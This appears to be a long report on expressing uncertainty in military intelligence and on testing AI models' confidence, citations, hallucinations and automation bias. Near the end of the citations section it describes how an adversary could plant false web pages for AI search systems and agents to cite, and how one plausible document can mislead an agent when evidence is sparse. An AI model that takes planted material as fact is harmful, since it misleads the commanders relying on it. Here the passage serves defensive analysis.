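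The evidence is limited, but it suggests a crossing, so "likely" is a fair summary. If the analyst merged the two ratings and wrote "we have low confidence that the brigade will cross", many readers would think a crossing unlikely and might leave the bank undefended. If the analyst wrote only "likely", the commander would not know that the estimate could change quickly.

The example's final sentence may be the most useful to a commander. Isaksen and McNaught, in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence* (2019), report interviews with 10 senior Norwegian officers, most of them generals or admirals, and eight intelligence analysts. All of them thought it important to know whether more collection and analysis could reduce the uncertainty enough to change a decision.

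Suppose there is a 65% chance that the brigade will cross the river. If it is going to cross, a drone has an 80% chance of finding bridging equipment. If it isn't, the chance is 10%. Finding equipment would raise the probability of a crossing to 94% (0.52/0.555), and finding none would lower it to 29% (0.13/0.445). A commander who would defend the bank at any probability above 20% will defend it whatever the drone finds, and can send the drone elsewhere. One who would defend it only above 50% has good reason to wait for the flight. A low confidence rating is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait, because that also depends on whether the drone's findings could change the commander's decision.

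The officers commonly felt that analysts' confidence ratings lacked transparency. Several said that analysts supplied plenty of facts but seemed reluctant to make predictions. Most wanted several scenarios if time allowed, each with its own likelihood and confidence, rather than only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. A language model can write extra scenarios in seconds, but someone still has to justify the likelihoods. Some analysts were sceptical about adding another time-consuming step to their work.

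The researchers chose a small group of people from one country, and the interviews were not about AI. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced officers find missing, but not of how common these views are.

### What senior officials wanted to know about AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, examines how analysts should present intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, a British government assessment body, commissioned it. The researchers asked when analysts should tell senior decision-makers about the use of AI, how to explain its limits, and what training and oversight would help.

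Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials responded to made-up outputs from a plausible AI classification system.

These officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually examined other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They thought its output could justify an investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action.

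A minority asked how the system had performed before, how experts had evaluated it and how its developers had trained it. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it. One said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision" because they knew so little about AI.

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend explanation in layers. Anyone should be able to understand the main report, and details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request, perhaps in an annex. The study also recommends training for analysts, basic briefings on AI for decision-makers, and short optional sessions with experts before high-stakes meetings. A national programme would accredit AI systems against minimum standards, and each organisation would check that a system suited its particular problem.

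Another recommendation is that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office responsible for the Yardstick, write guidance on uncertainty in AI-assisted intelligence. The government created this office after Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements before the Iraq war had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The guidance on uncertainty that the UK government published in March 2025, eleven months after the study, does not mention AI, though there may be separate guidance that is not public.

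Under one of the study's proposals, analysts would reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help them choose both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement, but this approach could hide information a commander needs.

A model's error rate and the relevance of its tests affect a judgement differently. Suppose extensive local checks show that 31% of a detector's alarms are right. A new alarm is then unlikely to be right, and analysts can have high confidence in that estimate. If another detector was right 90% of the time, but only in tests in a different climate, the likelihood might be high but the confidence should be low. A rating that combines likelihood and confidence could be "moderate" for both detectors. Analysts would do better to base the likelihood on the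 error rate, and the confidence on how closely the tests resemble the present case.

Participants generally agreed that the only thing most final reports need to say about AI is that analysts used it, because the analyst is responsible for weighing the tool's limits. This seems reasonable for ministers with a large assessment staff. It would not have been enough for readers of the report on the Chinese ship, who needed to know which claim had come from the chatbot.

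The study covers strategic decisions and expressly excludes operational and tactical ones. It also leaves out intelligence from allies and the possibility that an enemy might tamper with an AI system. A targeting cell with 72 seconds for each target has no time for the kind of expert briefing a minister can attend before a meeting. Layered explanation might still work there, with one line on the screen for the commander and the details available to a staff officer.

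Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them. The exercise recorded what information officials wanted but did not test whether it improved their decisions. The researchers also expect officials to ask for less assurance as they become used to AI. That would be worrying if the systems had not also become more reliable.

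### How analysts read the words

The Yardstick works only if readers understand its terms roughly as intended. The terms are supposed to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Dhami and colleagues tested them on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets.

Participants saw three charts, each linking 12 people to an insurgent group, and estimated the chance that each person was a member. On one chart, each link was labelled with one of the seven Yardstick terms or "roughly even chance". On the other two, the darkness or thickness of the line showed the probability.

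Participants understood most of the terms roughly as intended. The median estimates were 30% for "unlikely", 70% for "likely" and 85% for "highly likely", all within the British ranges. But the median for "realistic possibility" was 60%. If an analyst reported a realistic possibility that a truck was a launcher, the typical participant would have thought it more likely than not. The median for "remote chance" was 30%, well above both the 5% upper limit of its range and the 10% median for "highly unlikely". Individual estimates for "remote chance" ran from 5% to 65%.

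Lines conveyed probability no better than words did. On a measure of how closely estimates followed the intended probabilities, where 1 is perfect, words scored 0.80, line darkness 0.77 and line thickness 0.72. Only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. When a link appeared twice, participants gave the same estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Nobody told participants how to read the lines, and 81% took a darker line to mean a higher probability. With a legend, shading might still help a commander choose which of 50 trucks to look at first, but it is a poor basis for a decision about one truck.

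The participants were reading English as a foreign language and had no table of the intended ranges, which may explain part of the problem. But Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which British and Canadian analysts also overestimated "remote chance". They recommend that Britain stop using "realistic possibility".

### Would numbers be better?

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Most of the Norwegian officers also preferred words, although it was unclear how they related the words to the numerical scale. Critics point out that people interpret words differently, whereas everyone reads 60% as the same number.

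The Yardstick defines "likely" as 55–75%, so printing that range next to the word adds no precision. False precision is therefore a weak argument against printing the range, though it is a good argument against writing "63.7%".

Rounding a probability to a range also reduces accuracy much less than misreading a word does. A wrong probability worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the error. If the true probability is 72% and the reader assumes 65%, the middle of the "likely" range, the score worsens by 0.07² = 0.0049. If the true probability is 2.5% and the reader takes "remote chance" to mean 30%, it worsens by 0.275² = 0.0756, about 15 times as much.

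Numbers are also easier to combine. Suppose a truck is likely to be a launcher, and a launcher there is likely to stay until an aircraft arrives. The chance that the aircraft will find a launcher is between 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and 56% (0.75 × 0.75), so it could be anything from "unlikely" to "likely". A staff officer who had only the words might easily call it likely. According to research that Dhami and colleagues review, analysts guess when they combine such words, which makes them less accurate.

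Printing the ranges will not completely solve the problem. In other fields, number ranges in brackets, tables or pop-up notes have improved readers' interpretations only moderately, partly because some readers ignore them. Less research has examined whether understanding the probability better leads to better decisions.

False precision is a more serious concern with machines than with people. Software can print "73.4%" as easily as "about 70%", and the evidence may not support the extra digits. A single figure from a machine is useful if testers have checked its calibration in similar conditions. Human judgements are usually better expressed as a probability term with the percentage range it represents.

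### What a language model means by "unlikely"

When a language model drafts a report, it may also choose the probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher probabilities for the other words. For example, "possible" averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people, while "unlikely" and "likely" were about 5 points higher on average among the models. A person who reads a model's "unlikely" will therefore tend to picture a slightly lower probability than the model would give for the word. This difference is small compared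 with the disagreement among the Dutch analysts.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word represented. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano and three other small models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the error of about 25 points from always answering 50. This could be a problem for units that run small models on their own equipment because they can't rely on a connection to a larger one.

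*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 expressions of probability. Its median estimate for "highly likely" also differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to check probability words whenever software translates a foreign document.

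Petridis and colleagues did not compare the models with the Yardstick or Directive 203. Staff could put the official table in a prompt, but they would need to test whether the model followed it.

Even a model that uses words of uncertainty as people do may sound confident about wrong answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 express their uncertainty in words while answering questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They converted the words to numbers using human ratings of 115 expressions. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the wording tended to be more confident when the answer was correct. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its wording tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

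Duan and colleagues then calculated what each word should mean for a particular model, based on how often the model's answers using that word were right. If a headquarters found that 60% of its chatbot's "highly likely" statements were true, it could tell readers to treat the phrase as a 60% chance. It would have to repeat the measurement for each new version of the chatbot and each kind of question.

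Another approach is to train models to use the words correctly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases according to how people usually understand them. It estimates that confidence by comparing each claim with other answers from the same model, so a model that always made the same mistake would still sound confident.

For military reports, it would be simpler not to let the model choose the word. Software could look up the Yardstick term for a probability that testers have checked and print the range beside it. If nobody has checked the probability, an analyst should supply the estimate, or the report should make clear that there isn't one.

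## Tests of language models' confidence and citations

Before a headquarters can test a language model's probabilities, it has to obtain them. Staff can ask the model to state a probability, read the probabilities it computes for each word, or compare many of its answers to the same question. They can also use conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible answers instead of a single number.

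### Getting a probability out of a model

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. If an analyst asks how likely it is that the truck is a launcher, the model will reply with a figure such as 80%. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. But the model generates "80%" in the same way as the rest of its text, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ConfidenceBench* that such a number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

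A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some software lets staff read these probabilities, but they apply to the wording rather than to the facts it describes. Suppose the model is about to name the vehicle and gives 45% to "launcher", 40% to "TEL" (a military abbreviation for a type of launcher) and 15% to "tanker". The two terms for a launcher total 85%, but software that reads only the top token will report 45%. The figure can also be too high. If the model has just written two paragraphs arguing for a launcher, "launcher" may get nearly 100% even if the argument was weak.

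Many suppliers don't give customers access to token probabilities. Suppliers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and research cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that this training distorts token probabilities. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes a study of models trained this way, in which the probabilities they stated in words could be more reliable than their token probabilities.

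Sampling means asking a model the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers identify a launcher, the agreement is 80%. This can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide, but ten answers take ten times the computing. The answers are also not independent evidence, because they may all repeat the same mistaken report.

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%, as long as new cases resemble the test cases. Suppose staff know the true type of 1,000 vehicles that a model has examined. For each vehicle, they subtract the probability the model gave the true type from 1, so a higher result means a worse prediction. They then find the value that 90% of the results fall at or below, with a small correction for the number of cases. If this value is 0.85, the set for a new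 vehicle includes every type the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For the truck under the trees, the model might give 60% to launcher, 25% to fuel truck, 10% to crane and 5% to tank. The set is then "launcher or fuel truck", so the commander can see that the vehicle may still be a fuel truck.

The 90% is an average over all vehicles. If 100 of the 1,000 are launchers, the sets could contain the true type for 95% of the other vehicles and only 45% of the launchers, and still reach 90% overall.

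The method can also fail when somebody changes the model's settings, such as the temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. If staff halve the temperature, the truck's probabilities become about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. The "fuel truck" option, now below 15%, drops out of the set, although nobody has learned anything new about the truck.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this with eight small models and 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. On one group of difficult multiple-choice questions, with a target of 90%, the answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those in the test. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. The effect was milder for some other models and questions, and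 sometimes the sets became too cautious. A unit might easily make such a change, because lower precision lets a model run on a smaller computer. To guard against this, it could test every setting it may use and adopt the most cautious threshold, but the sets would be longer.

A change of subject causes a similar problem. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new question. It outperformed standard conformal prediction on a public benchmark, but it still needs some similar cases, and there may be none for a type of decoy that an enemy has just invented.

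### Expected calibration error

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, with more weight for bins that contain more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

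| Average stated confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| All answers | 100 | 75 | 75% | | 12.5 |

The ECE is 12.5 percentage points. The model's average confidence over all the answers is 83.5%, which is 8.5 points higher than its accuracy. The ECE is larger than this overall gap because underconfidence in the first bin does not cancel overconfidence in the others. A commander would probably care most about the third bin, because people are likely to act on answers given with 95% confidence, and one in five of those is wrong.

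The ECE depends on how testers group the answers into bins. If they put the same 100 answers into one bin, the ECE falls to 8.5 points. A model that was right 75% of the time and always stated 75% confidence would have an ECE of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A supplier that quotes an ECE should therefore also provide the table used to calculate it.

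### How often confident answers are right

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions after registering their plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right.

The average does not show how much the results differed between easy and hard questions. Almost all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when judging whether answers were correct, in a set where about half were deliberately false. This is another reason to be cautious about using one model to approve another's work.

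In one test, models had to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimate the chance that the prediction was correct to within a given number of years. For the narrowest margin, one year, their average estimate was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models that reason step by step before answering did much better on the test as a whole, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for ordinary chat models.

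ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best Brier score, 0.103, went to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

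The worst model, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as one of the two best. A source note that named only "Gemini 3.1" could refer to the worst model or to one of the two best. The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two best models have the same score to three decimal places, so this comparison is weak. One volunteer is also too few to show how people in general would do.

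Suppliers have released stronger models since both studies, and calibration may have improved. The effect of difficulty will probably take longer to disappear, since people show it too. This effect matters for intelligence work because staff seldom need a model to answer easy questions.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain by saying it does not know. Ordinary tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper whose title says that evaluating models for accuracy "incentivizes hallucinations".

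A test can remove the incentive to guess by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of four points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. A headquarters could set the penalty according to how much harm a false identification would do.

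In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama made something up for 30.0% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, because it declined to answer far more often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Analysts would soon stop using a tool that declined this often on questions it could answer. The paper recommends that a model that declines should suggest where the user could find the information.

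The wording of a question also affects how often models give false answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. The models made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what such a thing meant, and wrongly said yes 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. An analyst who wants to know what the enemy's 14th Rocket Brigade does should therefore probably ask first whether the brigade exists. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 among the six main models. Newer models may do better, but the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

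### Forecasts against human forecasters

A fair test of forecasting needs events that happened after the model's training ended, because the model may have read about the outcome of earlier ones. ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking people and models the same questions about future events. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analysed part of its data, with 21,302 forecasts by 500 people on 422 cases. ForecastBench's organisers had recruited these people through Facebook and the survey platform Prolific, so their forecasts are a baseline for the public, not for intelligence analysts.

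*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports older Brier scores from ForecastBench. The best model scored 0.136 without the human crowd's forecast and 0.122 with it. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.096. The model's improvement with the crowd's forecast suggests that part of a model's good score may come from human forecasts it has read. No public crowd forecast exists for a question such as whether an enemy brigade will cross a river by Friday, so a model would not have that help.

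*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 model a Brier score of 0.1352. Ten experts whom the forecasting site Metaculus had hired to answer a subset of the questions had a mean score of 0.1573 and a median of 0.0225, which is the figure the paper gives for them. Brier scores are normally means, and if o3's is one, o3 did slightly better than the experts, although their median makes them look far ahead.

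A few confident mistakes can raise the mean Brier score far above the median. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence and eight are right. The correct forecasts score 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each, so the median is 0.01 and the mean is 0.17. The median doesn't reflect the two mistakes, which are the forecasts that would hurt a commander.

The older ForecastBench scores are evidence that the best human forecasters outperformed the models of that time, but newer models may have caught up. Forecasting sites also choose questions with a clear answer and a fixed date, and many military questions have neither.

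### How an answer gets its citations

To let a chatbot answer from documents, software usually divides them into passages in advance and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into numbers too and looks for passages with similar numbers, often alongside an ordinary keyword search. It then gives the model the best matches, each with a label, and the model writes an answer that cites passages by their labels.

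The citation is therefore also text that the model generates. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by Van Dort and Heuss, who traced this process inside one model. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The search step also returns the closest passages even when none of them is relevant, so a model may receive eight reports about other trucks.

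Testers use two measures of citation quality. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that are supported by a citation. Suppose an answer about a port makes ten claims and cites one source for each of six, and five of those sources support their claims. Precision is 83% (five out of six) and recall is 50% (five out of ten). A system that cited sources only for its easiest claims could have perfect precision but no source for the claim that matters.

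Measured citation accuracy varies widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–68% for three AI search engines and about 31–79% for research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. *ReportBench* (2025) found that cited statements matched their sources 78.9% of the time for OpenAI's research agent and 72.9% for Google's. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), describes a 2026 study that judged about 11% of 98,020 claims to have insufficient support. The studies used different questions, models and definitions of support, so none of these figures is a general error rate for AI citations.

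Citation quality seems to depend heavily on the product. In the study by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. The corresponding figures for a Claude Haiku model were 30.1% and 12.3%. Differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, and the researchers attributed much of this to the providers' search systems. If they are right, published figures for a model will not predict its citation quality once a headquarters connects it to an in-house database.

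Research agents add further steps at which a source can be lost. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. Components that extracted or summarised text from a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences tested. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised everything a search returned made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. About 31% of those errors were fabrications, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

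When the researchers then told the assembling agent not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of other agents' notes, recall rose by five percentage points. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only 20 research questions and the automatic grader's judgments matched people's on 76% of a small sample. But the result is plausible, since a qualifier or a source can be lost each time a summary is summarized again.

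### Invented, misread, outdated and planted sources

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. *MuninAI* (2026) relays an estimate of about 146,000 invented citations in 2025 preprints and journal articles, so people evidently do not always catch them.

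Broken links are the easiest of these faults to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell below 1% in all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The check should be easier on a classified network where every report has a unique identifier, because software can look up each identifier in a register.

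A real source that does not support the claim is much harder to catch. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers by three models. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A different AI grader put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the estimate depends on the grader. The study found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so a reader can't assume that a careful-looking answer has sound citations.

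Rao and colleagues also counted stale links, which point to pages that once existed but have since disappeared. These made up about 65% of the broken links from OpenAI's research agent. For a commander, an old report that is still available is more dangerous than a stale link. A model can accurately cite a two-week-old report of a launcher that has since moved. The citation would be scored as correct on both precision and recall, and its link would work.

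An enemy could also plant a false report online for AI search systems to find and cite. Companies already design web pages for these systems to cite, a practice that *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* surveys. A planted page would exist, support the claim and perhaps be recent, so it could pass all the checks above. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that models may take in even more mass-produced false content than people do, because repetition does not bore them.

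Planted material is most dangerous where little else is available. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, found that when evidence is sparse, one plausible document can be enough to mislead an agent, because it makes up so much of what the agent reads. It is less clear how often anyone deliberately misleads an AI this way. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) cites a 2025 study of chatbots that referred to Kremlin disinformation, whose title attributes the problem to "information gaps, not manipulation". That is little comfort to an intelligence staff, because most of the questions they work on are information gaps. The best protection, as with any report that needs confirming, is a second source with its own access to the event.

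### Tests on military and intelligence material

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what problem it faces before anyone proposes a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents such as orders and intelligence summaries. Some reports were marked as unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. Twenty models, including several of the strongest available, wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. An AI grader checked the briefs against 1,257 requirements that the experts had written.

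The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered directly, 49% of those that needed several facts to be combined, and 33% of those that needed a judgement not found in any document. At least 60% of the failures were omissions, which a reader can still miss after checking every citation in a brief.

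The experts had also listed specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Each model averaged between three and five of these mistakes per brief. They were most common in the part of the brief that lists known facts, where the models made 44% of the possible mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for the requirements it covered. A headquarters that worries more about false statements than about gaps might reasonably prefer it to the overall winner. Giving the models more computing for reasoning made no consistent difference.

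No people wrote briefs for comparison, so the results do not show whether a human staff would have done better. Four trained planners who graded a sample agreed with one another only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They and the AI grader agreed even less about the listed mistakes, so a human brief probably would not have scored 100% either. The researchers say a planning team would have needed a week or more to write one, so a model's draft could save time if somebody checks it for gaps.

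Claude Fable 5.1's failures came from a content filter, not its analysis. The filter stopped nine of its briefs mid-sentence, with no message explaining why. A reader might mistake such a brief for a complete one, particularly if another program had tidied up the ending.

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models answer questions from 415 public reports on conflicts, sanctions and similar subjects, a task closer to an analyst's daily work. Finding the reports was the easier part, as a plain keyword search returned at least one relevant passage in its top ten results for at least 93% of questions.

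The researchers then gave six freely available models the right passages and asked them 250 questions. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparisons, 47% of inferences and 70% of questions about risk. "Flawed" includes minor faults, and 9% of all answers contained serious fabrication. A language model had written the questions and reference answers, and the human annotators were the researchers and their colleagues. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so the rates may overstate the errors of a current system, but MA-Bench found a similar drop in performance from stated facts to inferences in much newer models.

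Two other benchmarks are mainly relevant to units that run models on their own equipment. *WARBENCH* (2026) compared nine models on military decisions and found that the open-source models did consistently worse than the leading closed ones, particularly with complex terrain and very unequal forces. In *SALUTE* (2026), a small model adapted to defence material beat the general model it was based on in all eight tasks. In one example, two general models chose a plausible but wrong reason for a step in military surveying. Extra training on doctrine may help a model avoid that sort of mistake, but it would not reveal whether a current informant is lying.

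### From public tests to secret files

Civilian tests are probably most relevant to military use for faults that arise inside the model. A model that drops a qualifier from a web page can also drop one from an intercept, and GeopoliticalQA shows that supplying the right passages does not prevent errors. The percentages from civilian tests are a poor guide to military performance because they depend on the search system, the documents and the difficulty of the questions.

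Classified archives have some advantages over the web. Their reports have known originators and dates, and outsiders cannot easily add documents. But an enemy can feed false information to an informant or send a misleading radio message, and the resulting report will be a real document with a correct identifier. The model is also unlikely to have seen classified material in training, so it has little to compare a surprising report with.

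Sparse evidence makes most of the problems worse. Questions become harder, and Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard questions. The search step returns weaker matches, and a single false report has more influence on the answer. Public benchmarks seldom reproduce these conditions. MA-Bench comes fairly close by including unconfirmed and conflicting reports, but it does not measure how a model copes with an opponent who has studied it.

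A headquarters can learn more by testing the system on its own files. Analysts could take closed cases with known outcomes, give the system only the reports available at the time, and check 200 of its claims against the cited sources. If 30% are unsupported, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 24% to 36%. Analysts could also use these cases to measure how often the system is right when it states 90% confidence, if it gives enough answers at that level. The staff would need to include some cases in which the enemy deceived them, though they may know least about those cases.

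## Experiments on people who take machine advice under time pressure

A decision aid can do well in tests and still lead to bad decisions, because its users may accept its mistakes or ignore its correct answers. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

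Algorithm aversion is the unwarranted rejection of a machine's advice. It is the counterpart of automation bias, and a measure that reduces one may increase the other.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

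Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right.

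Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right about half the time, so it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed a little under half of the answers it contradicted.

Horowitz and Kahn scored people on one index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. If the comparison holds, a one-day course on AI could make some officers more likely to defer to AI advice.

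But nobody assigned people to learn more or less about AI, so other differences between them may explain the curve. The estimate for those who knew the most about AI is also uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Most people in this experiment had good reason to consider changing their answers. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, which is barely better than chance. A person with that record could reasonably follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training". Following every recommendation would have given them the right answer about 50% of the time, so deferring would have lowered the average participant's accuracy only slightly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how much harm deferring does.

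People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes affecting accuracy that were improvements rose from about half at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

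The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

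Both rates understate how often wrong advice made people change a right answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI. Cadets got 77% right in practice and the public 52%, so a rough estimate is that wrong advice may have changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers (8.3/77) and 35% of the public's (18.2/52).

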